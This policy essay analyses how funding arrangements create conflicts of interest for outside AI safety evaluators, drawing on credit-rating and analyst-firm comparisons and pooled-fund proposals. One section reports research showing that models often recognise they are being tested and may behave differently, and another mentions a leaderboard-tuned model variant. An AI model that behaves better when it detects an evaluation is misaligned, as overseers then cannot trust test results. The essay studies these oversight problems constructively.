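Unlike Gartner, whose analysts decide the ratings, Arena bases its scores on votes by members of the public who don't know which models they are comparing. A developer can't win over those voters in meetings, but it could still benefit if Arena's staff favoured it when deciding how often to show models, when to retire them or how to calculate scores. Arena promises to use the same methods regardless of commercial interest. It also publishes its ranking code and some of the votes, so outsiders can check part of its work, which they can't do with a Magic Quadrant.

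Artificial Analysis, another company that ranks AI models, combines results from several benchmarks into an overall score. It sells companies strategy advice, workshops and custom tests, and invites model developers to ask about "private benchmarking and launch support". Its *State of AI* (2025) lists performance figures, brand assets and "independent validation" as part of the launch support. Like analyst firms' reprints, this material is most useful to a company with good results.

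Artificial Analysis' *Access the world's leading insights on AI* states that companies cannot pay for results, changes to its methods or a place on its website. This rule doesn't cover what a developer may learn from private tests, or whether the developer can keep a bad result secret. But Artificial Analysis aims to test leading models itself within 24 hours of release. If it bases its ranking on those new results, a developer can't carry over a lucky score from private testing.

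## Where rating software vendors differs from testing frontier AI

Arena and Artificial Analysis resemble Gartner fairly closely because they sell services to companies they rank. METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators that look for dangers in unreleased models differ from analyst firms in several ways, most of which make their conflicts of interest worse. Their main advantage is that other people can sometimes rerun their tests.

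| | Analyst firms | Evaluators of unreleased AI models | Conflict for AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | Thousands | A few developers | Worse |
| Whether buyers also pay | Yes, they provide most of the income | Rarely, though donors and governments fund some evaluators | Worse |
| Who a bad report harms | Mainly the company that bought the product | Customers, but also people who never used the model | Mostly worse |
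| How soon an error comes to light | After months or years, if at all | Quickly for abilities that users can test, slowly or never for hidden dangers | Mixed |
| Who controls access | Partly the vendor, but analysts can talk to its customers | The developer, until release | Worse |
| Type of result | Opinion | Partly a measurement that others can repeat | Better, within limits |

### What one client is worth

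Gartner has thousands of clients, while only a handful of developers build the most advanced AI models. A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose one client supplies a share *s* of an evaluator's revenue and will leave unless the evaluator softens a report. If the evaluator gives in, somebody exposes it with probability *p*, and exposure costs it a share *d* of its revenue over the same period. Refusing costs *s* for certain, and softening costs *p* × *d* on average. An evaluator that cares only about money will therefore soften the report only if

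*s* > *p* × *d*

If *p* is 10% and *d* is 80%, the threshold is 8%. A vendor that supplies 0.1% of an analyst firm's revenue falls far below it, because the firm would risk losing 8% of its revenue, on average, to keep 0.1%. An evaluator with four equal developer clients gets 25% of its revenue from each, about three times the threshold.

These values of *p* and *d* are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. The next table holds *d* at 80% and varies the chance of exposure.

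| Chance of exposure | Threshold for *s* | Equal clients needed before softening stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 1,250 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 125 |
| 10% | 8% | 13 |
| 30% | 24% | 5 |
| 50% | 40% | 3 |

At a 10% chance of exposure, an evaluator would need 13 clients of equal size to have a financial reason to stay honest, and there are fewer leading developers than that. With only four clients, the chance of exposure would have to be above about 31%.

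The table also shows why thousands of clients may not be enough to protect an analyst firm. Courts treat Gartner's placements as opinion, and it is hard to prove one wrong, so Gartner's chance of exposure could be tiny. If that chance is 0.1%, the threshold falls to 0.08%, and Gartner would profit from softening a report for a vendor that brings in 0.1% of its revenue. Exposure would probably also cost Gartner much less than 80% of its revenue, because some buyers already use the Magic Quadrant without believing it.

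Regulators in other industries limit how much a rater can depend on one client. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) bars a registered US credit-rating agency from issuing a rating requested by a client that supplied 10% or more of its net revenue in the last financial year. An agency that earned equal revenue from each of ten clients could not issue a rating that any of them requested. The Securities and Exchange Commission has enforced this rule against an agency that it also found "unduly influenced by business considerations", according to FindKnowDo's *Credit Rating Agency Settles SEC Charges for Conflict of Interest Violations*.

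Accountants have a more flexible rule, set out in *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021) by IESBA, which writes the profession's international ethics standards. If a listed company or similar client supplies more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years in a row, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review the audit before it gives its opinion. If this continues for five years, the firm must normally resign. It can stay if a regulator or professional body agrees that this is in the public interest, for example because no other firm could do the work. AI evaluators might need that exception often, since few organisations can test frontier models.

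### What the calculation leaves out

The client in this model always carries out its threat. If a client worth 25% had only a 30% chance of leaving, refusing would cost the evaluator 7.5% on average, just under the 8% threshold. Professional norms would also lead many evaluators to refuse to mislead their readers, whatever the consequences.

The model also assumes that the evaluator makes a deliberate choice. But people who like a client, or have worked with it for months, may give its explanations the benefit of the doubt without noticing. They don't weigh the risk of exposure first, so this bias can occur even when the client supplies very little revenue.

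Looking at clients one at a time misses leniency towards a whole industry. Suppose an evaluator has 20 clients, each providing 5% of its revenue. Losing one would not put it over the 8% threshold. But if a harsh report on one developer also scares off a second, the evaluator loses 10% of its revenue. It may then go easy on every developer, even though none has threatened it.

Finally, developers could hurt METR by withdrawing their cooperation, even though they pay it no fees, and the model leaves this out. If METR worked equally with four developers and one withdrew, it would lose a quarter of its chances to test unreleased models. Its donors might also be less willing to fund an evaluator that developers no longer give access to. For an evaluator like METR, *s* should include the share of its work that depends on one developer's cooperation.

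### What economists' models add

Economists have studied this trade-off in more detail for credit-rating agencies. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in a working paper later published as *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), describe an agency that privately learns whether an investment looks good or bad. It then offers the issuer a rating, and the issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. Investors can discover a lie only if the investment defaults, and they then ignore the agency's ratings. The agency inflates its ratings whenever the fee exceeds the expected loss from damage to its reputation, the same comparison as *s* > *p* × *d*.

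Unlike the simple model, theirs includes investors who take ratings at face value, and inflating ratings becomes more profitable as the number of these investors grows. It also finds that agencies are more tempted to favour large issuers and repeat issuers, which describes AI developers well. Competition between agencies can make inflation worse, because an issuer that dislikes one rating can buy another. If the issuer has to pay upfront whatever the rating, the agency loses its reason to inflate, but it may also put less effort into the work.

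In this model, investors value a good rating more when they think the agency's analysis is precise, so the agency can charge more for a false one. But precision also makes investors more likely to catch the agency. A highly respected AI test could create the same temptation to sell false results, since a good result on it would be worth more to a developer.

The model in Frenkel (2015), *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation*, comes closest to the situation of AI evaluators. A rating agency wants investors to think it credible but also wants issuers to know privately that it is lenient. In markets with few issuers, wanting a reputation for leniency can lead the agency to inflate ratings. One lenient report may therefore be worth more to the agency than its fee, because it can bring in future business. An evaluator that charges a fixed fee for each job can still have this incentive.

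A rater's other income also matters. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, find that concern for reputation keeps an agency honest only if it earns enough from sources other than rating complex products. If rating those products becomes a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates ratings once its reputation is good enough. Gartner may earn enough from other sources to meet this condition, but a company that does little except test frontier models for their developers probably doesn't.

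Cole and Cooley reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Rating Agencies*. They find that reputation leads agencies to make sound assessments even when issuers pay, though some distortion remains because issuers can keep ratings they have bought to themselves. This is more reassuring for bonds than for AI safety tests, because investors can see which bonds default.

Both *p* and *d* can also change over time. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, point out that the value of a good reputation depends on fee income, default rates and competition to hire analysts. Losing business can also make a rater more lenient. Baghai and Becker, in *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, found that after a procedural mistake shut Standard & Poor's out of much of the market for rating commercial mortgage securities, the agency eased its standards compared with other agencies and won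 back some of the business.

### Who pays, who suffers and who finds out

More than three quarters of Gartner's contract value comes from clients other than technology vendors, and proof that Gartner had softened its ratings would give many of them a reason to leave. When developers fund an AI evaluator, the people misled by a soft report are not the ones paying for it. If the softening is exposed, the evaluator loses income only if developers stop valuing its reports, for example because regulators and customers no longer believe them. METR's donors are more like Gartner's non-vendor clients in this respect, since they could stop giving.

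A legal requirement to have models evaluated could weaken this discipline further. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) describes how issuers came to need a credit rating before they could sell their debt to banks, pension funds and other regulated investors. They were in effect buying a licence, and demand for a licence can survive even when few people trust the ratings.

A company that buys bad payroll software suffers most of the harm itself, and it could have called other customers or asked for a trial first. A dangerous AI model might hurt people who never used it, such as patients at a hospital attacked with its help. Those patients didn't choose the evaluator and have no contract to cancel. But a serious incident would attract regulators and journalists, so being exposed for a flawed evaluation could damage an AI evaluator more than a bad Magic Quadrant would hurt Gartner.

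If an evaluator wrongly reports that an AI model can't do a certain kind of programming, users can discover the mistake within days of the model's release. A software buyer may need a year to discover that a product is poor, and can't always tell whether to blame the product or the people who installed it. But a mistaken report that a model doesn't deceive its overseers could go unnoticed for much longer. Before anyone discovers the mistake, the developer may replace the model, or other safeguards may prevent any harm.

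The developer chooses which version of a model and which documents an evaluator sees, which makes errors harder to find. Cohn, Rajan and Strobl (2013) model an issuer that can manipulate the information a rating agency receives. In their model, stricter checks sometimes lead to more manipulation because passing them is worth more. Nothing suggests that developers routinely manipulate what safety evaluators see, but Meta gave Arena a version of Llama 4 customised to win votes.

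### How far repeatable tests protect evaluators

Gujarat's pollution auditors reported readings that anyone with the right equipment could repeat, but many were false. A repeatable measurement protects readers only if somebody repeats it, and outsiders need the developer's permission to test a model before its release. After release, they can test the public model, but usually not an earlier version or one without safeguards.

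A second evaluator also needs the questions, and sharing them can spoil the test. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express a question's power to tell models apart as

φ(θ − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

Here θ is the question's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best models, and φ is highest when the two are equal. The last term, *z*, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far developers or models have learned what to expect. If a secret question has a power of 0.8, its power falls to 0.4 when *z* reaches 0.5. Esposito and Zhang therefore recommend keeping questions secret while publishing the procedures. Outsiders could then check the method but couldn't rerun the test.

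Keeping test sets private doesn't guarantee a better benchmark either. When Dave and colleagues switched their simulated market from public to private test sets, scores moved closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but further from it on a few.

Even a perfect rerun checks only the test the first evaluator chose. If that evaluator tested for hacking skills but not deception, a second evaluator can confirm the hacking score without learning anything about deception. And if the first evaluator made little effort to draw out the model's abilities, a rerun will easily reproduce the same misleadingly low score.

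A model's test results depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and organises its work. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports that the same scaffold raised one model to the top score on one measure and left another model's score unchanged. The evaluator's choice of scaffold therefore partly determines the result.

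Writing instructions for an automated tester also takes judgement. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute used an AI auditor to set up situations in which a model might sabotage its task. In one setting, they told the auditor that its ultimate goal was to find misalignment. In another, they removed that line and described the task as a benign evaluation. Both are reasonable ways to test a model, but an evaluator that wanted to find little misalignment could choose the second and still report it accurately.

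Evaluators often also use AI models to grade the answers. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), a test of building web applications, compared several graders' judgments at each step. Human reviewers agreed with each other 89% to 94% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 agreed with each other 88% of the time, but GPT-5.2 agreed with the other AI graders only 33% to 39% of the time. Two evaluators could therefore run the same test on the same model and publish very different scores just because they used different graders.

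The evaluator also has to put the result into words. If a model completes 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, the evaluator could write that it failed most of them or that it can already do many. Both are accurate, and rerunning the test won't show which is fairer. Gartner's analysts make similar choices, but readers have fewer numbers to check them against.

### When the model recognises the test

Software doesn't usually behave differently when it is being tested, though the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did. An AI model may do so without anyone having programmed it to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell tests from real use in 746 transcripts. Each model's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%,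 and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

This experiment measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they do so unprompted or change their behaviour. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), system cards typically report only how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a figure of about 9% of transcripts for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation. The true rate of recognition could be higher, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

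The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5 internally to make it less inclined to say it was in a test. In some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave when researchers gave it a staged opportunity. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding that when reasoning models state a belief that they are being tested, this has little effect on what they do. Models could also behave worse in a test if they realise that their actions have no real consequences.

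If a model does behave better during tests, a second evaluator who repeats them will get the same reassuring result, so their agreement would be poor evidence that the model is safe. The evaluator has to decide how much weight to give the result, and a developer has an interest in that decision. *A Calibrated Instrument* also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. An evaluator that feared losing its client might have published the good result with a caveat instead.

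### The case against the comparison

A critic could argue that vendors court Gartner to get a flattering position to show buyers, while developers hire evaluators because they need to know whether their models are dangerous. An accident could bring a developer lawsuits, new laws and lost customers. On this view, an AI evaluator is more like a security tester whom a company pays to break into its own network, and the company wastes its money if the tester holds back findings to please it. The critic could add that NetScout failed to prove that Gartner sold ratings, so the analyst firms' record is a weak basis for suspecting anyone else.

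The comparison with security testers works well for private advice, but developers also cite outside evaluators in system cards, which customers and regulators read. A developer's safety team may want the evaluator to find every fault, while the people responsible for the launch date hope it finds none. These aims conflict most when a finding could delay a release. Apollo's critical reports show that an evaluator can publish bad news and keep its client, but they don't show what the evaluator would do if the client threatened to leave.

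The critic is right that we can't infer how biased AI evaluators are from the analyst firms' record. The record is more useful as evidence that such bias is hard to establish, even in court. Credit-rating agencies and pollution auditors better illustrate how payment affects ratings when the rated party buys the assessment itself. But analyst firms are the closer comparison for an evaluator like Irregular, which also sells developers security advice.

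## Ways to pay AI evaluators that limit developers' control

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, it will have much the same control over that auditor as Gujarat's factories had over theirs before the reforms. Under other arrangements, someone else chooses the auditor, pays it, or does both.

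A developer can influence an evaluator by choosing it, setting its fee, threatening to end the work or seeing the findings in time to object. The table shows who usually has these powers under five arrangements.

| | Who chooses the evaluator | Who sets the fee | Who can end the relationship | Who sees the findings first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | The developer | The developer and evaluator negotiate it | Either side | The developer |
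| Donor-funded work | The developer and evaluator agree to work together | No fee, but donors decide the size of grants | The developer, by refusing access, or the donors | Usually the developer |
| Government funding | A public body | The government, through its budget | The government, or the developer if no law requires access | The public body, and usually the developer |
| Payment by users or insurers | The user or insurer | The payer and evaluator negotiate it | Either side | The payer |
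| Pooled fund | The fund | The fund | The fund, or a body that licenses evaluators | Depends on the fund's rules |

### Direct contracts and donations

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture, a large consulting firm, would place evaluators inside Anthropic to test its models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic is paying for the evaluations directly. It said pooled or government money would be better but neither was available yet (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026).

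Accenture is also the biggest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and it helps other businesses adopt AI, so it may lose business if it finds that Anthropic's models are unsafe. On the day of the announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter on evaluators who work inside developers. In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the Forum asks that such evaluators have no other significant business with the developer and accept no contingent payment. Accenture appears to fail the first condition. However, unlike many specialist evaluators, it is large enough that it could afford to lose Anthropic's fees.

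Evaluators funded by donations don't need developers' fees, but they still need developers to give them access. Anthropic has started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic could still end that access.

Donors can also have conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the Forum's members are closely tied to the AI industry through their funders and through staff who move between the two. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman adds that the Forum's independence standard allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Other critics object to some evaluators' links with effective altruism, a charitable movement that has put a lot of money into AI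 safety (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*).

These complaints suggest opposite biases. A donor who owns part of a developer gains from reassuring findings, while one who fears that AI will cause a catastrophe may be more willing to fund alarming ones. Neither complaint shows that a donor has changed a result, but both are reasons for an evaluator to seek funding from several unrelated donors.

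### Governments, users and insurers

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that government money suits tests that need classified information or a high degree of independence from developers. It warns that having a public body do everything itself is expensive and does little to help other evaluators get started. Hiring outside experts brings in skills but takes more coordination. Grants leave room for experiments but give the government less control over quality. The paper is about who should design the tests, but the same trade-offs probably apply to running them.

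*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that evaluators could be paid by insurers, or by businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, instead of by developers. It gives insurers particular attention because they want an accurate picture of the risk, while a developer may only want a favorable report. It also notes that there is little evidence on how well any alternative to payment by developers works.

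Technology buyers already provide most of Gartner's income, so AI users could plausibly pay for evaluations too. But a hospital will mainly want to know whether a model gives good medical answers. It has less reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon, and if someone else pays for that test and publishes the result, the hospital can read it for free.

Insurers also have limited interest in the worst risks. An insurer that covers a developer's claims up to $100 million loses $100 million whether an accident causes $100 million of damage or $10 billion, so it has no financial reason to pay for tests that distinguish between the two. It also has little reason to worry about harm the developer isn't liable for. Koivula and Tlaie, who propose a pooled fund, expect insurers to help eventually by charging less for models that outsiders have tested, but think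 this would require stronger liability laws.

### Paying evaluators without seeing their findings

The most detailed plan for a pooled fund is in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026), by Uma Kalkar, Rumman Chowdhury and two colleagues. Under the plan, evaluators would become licensed "independent verification organizations". Companies would pay for evaluations but couldn't choose their evaluators.

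An oversight body would license the evaluators and review the quality of their work. A fund administrator would collect the money, assign the evaluators and pay them. The administrator would operate under the oversight body but have separate governance, in which neither companies nor evaluators could take part. An evaluation would go roughly as follows:

1. The law makes companies pay a fee in advance, based on how much evaluation their models are likely to need.
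2. Evaluators bid for the job with a plan that sets out the question, the version of the model, their methods and the evidence they need.
3. A committee rules out bids with inadequate methods, expertise, security or staffing, and compares prices only among the rest. If several evaluators qualify, they take turns or compete for the work.
4. The company can object to the committee's choice if it documents a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it can't pick a replacement.
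5. The administrator pays in stages, for example when the evaluator finishes collecting data, hands over its evidence and submits its final assessment.
6. The company and the oversight body receive the full report, but the administrator does not.

The administrator can pay evaluators without seeing their findings because payment depends only on whether certified staff did the work and followed the plan. Evaluators earn the same whether their report is reassuring or alarming, and they get no bonus for finding more faults. Because the administrator hasn't read the report, it can't withhold payment over harsh findings, even if it worries about upsetting the companies that finance the fund.

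Someone still has to check that the evaluator followed its plan, which is hard without looking at the evidence. The oversight body could check and give the administrator a yes or no, but Kalkar and colleagues don't clearly give it that job. They also want every evaluation to end with a public statement of the overall result, so the administrator will know which evaluators have been harsh when it assigns the next job. Keeping the report from the administrator therefore protects an evaluator's pay for its current job better than its chances of getting another.

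Unlike the Gujarat bonus, payment by milestone doesn't reward accuracy. An evaluator could propose an unambitious plan, follow it exactly and receive the full fee. To prevent this, the oversight body would review some evaluations at random, along with those that have the most serious consequences or attract credible complaints. Evaluators would redo unsupported work at their own expense and could lose their licences. The fund would keep a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use.

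Many of the bodies in this plan don't exist yet. Two of its authors also run a project that provides shared testing methods, which the fund would support with grants, so they have some interest in the fund being created.

### A simpler fund, with voluntary payments

A year earlier, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) proposed a simpler fund in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press. Their fund would also select and pay the evaluators, but it would start with voluntary contributions. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, bring in the first companies and money.

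| | Kalkar and colleagues | Koivula and Tlaie |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | Required by law | Voluntary, with donations as a supplement |
| Size | Based on expected evaluation work | About 0.05% of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI |
| Who runs the fund | An administrator with no companies in its governance | An independent non-profit with input from industry and civil society |
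| Repeated work with one developer | Evaluators may take turns if several qualify | Evaluators must move on after a set period |
| Payment | By milestone, without seeing the findings | Not specified |

Koivula and Tlaie estimate that a charge of 0.05% of spending would come to between $10 million and $50 million for each leading company. It would grow automatically if the company built more data centres, but a company's spending isn't a very good guide to how much testing its models need. The charge looks affordable, since Anthropic expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in its work with Accenture.

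The bigger difference is whether a company can leave. Kalkar and colleagues point to Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about posts. Meta paid for the board through a trust that initially received $130 million for six years. Meta can't take that money back, but the board still relies on the company for more. A voluntary fund for AI evaluators would similarly depend on developers whenever their contributions came up for renewal.

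The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes an option between the two plans. A federal clearinghouse would accredit evaluators and assign them to audits, but developers could choose whether to join and pay the fee.

### An example with five developers and six evaluators

Suppose five developers each pay $12 million a year into a fund. The fund spends $50 million of the $60 million total on five evaluations, one for each developer, and keeps the rest for repeat tests and administration. It checks six eligible evaluators for conflicts of interest, then draws one for each developer. No evaluator is given a second evaluation until all six have had a chance to do one.

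Evaluator 1 sells advice to A, the founder of evaluator 2 owns shares in B, and the main donor to evaluator 3 has large investments in C and D.

| Developer | Excluded because of a conflict | Still available | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1, 3, 5, 6 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2, 5, 6 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 2, 5 | 5 |
| E | None | 2, 3 | 3 |

Evaluator 2 is not selected this year. Only two candidates remain by the fourth draw, so a fund this small could not handle many more conflicts of interest.

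Suppose evaluator 4 writes a report that A dislikes. The evaluator gets $10 million for the evaluation and another $15 million a year from donors and governments. If A had hired it directly, A could hire a different evaluator the next year and cut evaluator 4's income by 40%.

A has no fee to withhold from a compulsory fund and no say in the next draw, but it could leave a voluntary fund. If it did, the fund would pay for four evaluations a year, and each evaluator's average income from it would fall from $8.3 million to $6.7 million. Evaluator 4 would lose about 7% of its expected total income, just under the 8% threshold calculated earlier for when softening a report is profitable. But the other five would also lose $1.7 million each, so they might all become more careful about upsetting A.

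A's remaining influence comes from controlling access to the model. If the fund pays by milestone and A delivers the model late or withholds documents, evaluator 4 may be unable to finish collecting data. The evaluator could then wait indefinitely for some or all of its $10 million, even though A doesn't control the fund.

| Arrangement | How A could punish evaluator 4 | Likely loss to evaluator 4 |
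|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | Hire another evaluator next year | $10 million a year |
| Voluntary fund | Leave the fund | About $1.7 million a year |
| Either fund, with pay by milestone | Withhold the model or documents | Up to $10 million |
| Either fund, if a report of insufficient evidence earns full payment | Withhold the model or documents | No fees, but the report is less useful |

Kalkar and colleagues partly address this by proposing that an arbitrator decide disputes over access and that evaluators be allowed to conclude that they lack enough evidence for a finding. Allowing that conclusion would protect an evaluator's income only if the fund treated such a report as finished work. Regulators would also have to take the report seriously, because a developer with something to hide might prefer "insufficient evidence" to a damaging result.

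A developer can also reward friendly evaluators in ways that are hard to prove, such as answering their questions faster. Those evaluators would then produce more thorough reports, which could help them win later jobs if the fund considers the quality of past work. Assigning jobs purely by lottery would remove this advantage, but it would also prevent the fund from favouring the best evaluators.

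*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that money alone doesn't make an evaluator independent. The researchers studied twelve African evaluation projects and separated who designed the tests from who controlled the computing power, data, funding and model access. Groups that designed their own tests without controlling these resources never had more than partial independence. The sample is small, and the result isn't very surprising because the researchers defined independence partly by whether a group could run its tests without relying on others. But an evaluator with guaranteed pay and no guaranteed access to models would also have to rely on others to run its tests.

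Developers can also be slow to provide the access they promise. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms give them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

### Selling advice to a developer under test

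Even if a fund pays for evaluations, evaluators may still be free to sell developers something else. Critics attack Gartner for this kind of conflict of interest. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists as an "obvious caveat" that no organisation should provide services to developers and later audit them. Kalkar and colleagues also want to bar evaluators from selling advice or help with fixing faults to companies they evaluate, and compare this to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's limits on auditors.

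Some options are milder. Suppose an evaluator tests developers A and B and earns $20 million a year, including $4 million for advising A and $2 million for advising B.

| Rule | Income lost | Expertise lost | Conflict that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban on advising developers it tests | $6 million | The evaluator learns less about their problems, and they lose a well-informed adviser | None from advice |
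| Separate staff for tests and advice | None, but it may need a second team | Testers can't use what the advisers learn | The firm still wants to keep its clients |
| No advice for 18 weeks around each release | Up to $6 million, depending on how often A and B release models | Advice stops when a developer may need it most | The client may return after the test |
| Advice to one developer capped at 10% of last year's income | $2 million | Little | Up to $2 million from each developer |

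Separating the staff would cost the least, but it didn't fully work at India's credit-rating agencies. It would also be difficult for a small evaluator, which may have only one or two people who understand a subject such as virology.

A quiet period works for Forrester because it doesn't rate the same market constantly. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between releases at leading AI developers. If each release brought an 18-week quiet period, the periods would overlap and the rule would become a full ban. A much shorter period would allow advice but do little to reduce the evaluator's interest in getting the next contract.

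A cap on revenue from any one client, like those some analyst firms have used, limits how much an evaluator can lose if a developer leaves. But the evaluator might still have to judge its own advice, even if the developer had paid little for it.

A ban on advisory work that covers only the developers an evaluator tests seems the best of these options. Evaluator 1 in the example could keep A as an advisory client and test the other four developers. Fewer evaluators could then test A, and if all six advised it, none could. The fund might therefore have to limit how many evaluators can advise the same developer.

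Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, an evaluator's report would describe each serious problem and the evidence that would show the developer had solved it. The developer would have to find the solution itself or hire someone other than the evaluator to help.

### Objections to pooled and public funding

One objection is that there aren't enough qualified evaluators to assign. According to a footnote in NTIA's *fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem*, Anthropic told the US government that most people skilled at attacking AI models to find their weaknesses worked for developers. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, favoured more federal support for independent evaluators. If only two of the six evaluators in the example could test for hacking skills, and one of them advised A, only one would be eligible for the random draw for A's hacking test.

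Kalkar and colleagues would spend part of the fund on training and new evaluators, and would let specialists join a team led by another organisation. This should help eventually, but becoming an expert in virology or computer security takes years. A fund that started tomorrow would probably have to accept some conflicts of interest and ask a second evaluator to repeat the work.

Assignment could also be too slow, since inviting bids, checking for conflicts and hearing objections before every release might take longer than the two months between models. The fund could avoid most of this delay by assigning an evaluator to a developer for a year at a time. The evaluator would then know the company's systems before a new model arrived, but would also have longer to grow close to the staff. Koivula and Tlaie's rule that evaluators must eventually move on would limit that risk.

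Political pressure is harder to avoid. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies and exposed them to more partisan influence. It still wants a federal clearinghouse, but with private evaluators doing the testing. Kalkar and colleagues say it may be wise to put the oversight body outside government, partly to protect it from political shifts and limits on pay. Even then, a publicly accountable body would approve the fund's budget and fees, and politicians could try to influence that decision. Fees set by law would at least continue if a government lost interest.

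Finally, developers might gain control of the fund, because they would provide most of its money and know more about the models than its staff. A company that influenced the administrator could affect every evaluator at once. Under direct contracts, an evaluator that loses one client can look for another, but if the fund paid for nearly all evaluations, an evaluator it stopped hiring would have few other clients to turn to.

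Large developers already have an advantage in shaping the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House showed its unpublished framework for reviewing advanced models mainly to big companies and left out most open-source developers. A fund could reduce this advantage by publishing its rules, keeping developers out of its governance and choosing among qualified evaluators by lottery. Donors and governments could also keep paying for some evaluations directly, so that evaluators could continue to work if the fund stopped choosing them.

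## What evaluators should disclose, and who should check them

A compulsory fund would need a new law, but evaluators can publish more about their arrangements without one. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard for this, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, includes a checklist. The standard came out in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, founded and chairs the Forum.

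### What the Forum's standard asks for

AEF-1 sets conditions for a single evaluation. The evaluator should at least be able to send the model open-ended requests, and ideally examine its internals. It also needs enough time and computing power to explore, and control over the scope, the methods and how it presents the results. Adan and colleagues, who summarise these conditions, point out that the standard assumes the evaluator has access, so it does little for one that developers ignore.

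AEF-1 bars the developer from controlling the evaluator's organisation or finances. It also covers payment that depends on the evaluation's results, and SecureBio meets that term by refusing all such funding. Kalkar and colleagues say that people who own shares in the developer directly, or whose immediate family do, should stay out of the evaluation. Gartner's rule is broader, since its analysts can't own shares in any company in the sectors they cover.

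SecureBio helped write the AEF-1 standard and has adopted it, and METR included a completed AEF-1 checklist in its frontier risk report. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money from others. In applying the standard, it promises to disclose in every public report which arrangement applied. A developer can identify confidential business information for SecureBio to redact, but cannot make it conceal an unfavourable finding. SecureBio also states whether its redactions materially affect the conclusions.

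Evaluators fill in the checklist themselves, and nobody outside appears to verify the answers. Even accurate answers can leave out a conflict, as Bak-Coleman shows. Evaluators state on the checklist whether anyone on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. A tester who left the developer last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no.

Bak-Coleman found cases at METR involving both possible future jobs and past jobs with developers. One person who worked on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there, and METR answered no to the question about employment. Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have volunteered this although the question didn't require it. The frontier risk report covered OpenAI among others, but its checklist omitted that one contributor had recently left OpenAI.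 Scientific journals usually ask about past interests too, and *PNAS*, for example, counts those from the previous 48 months.

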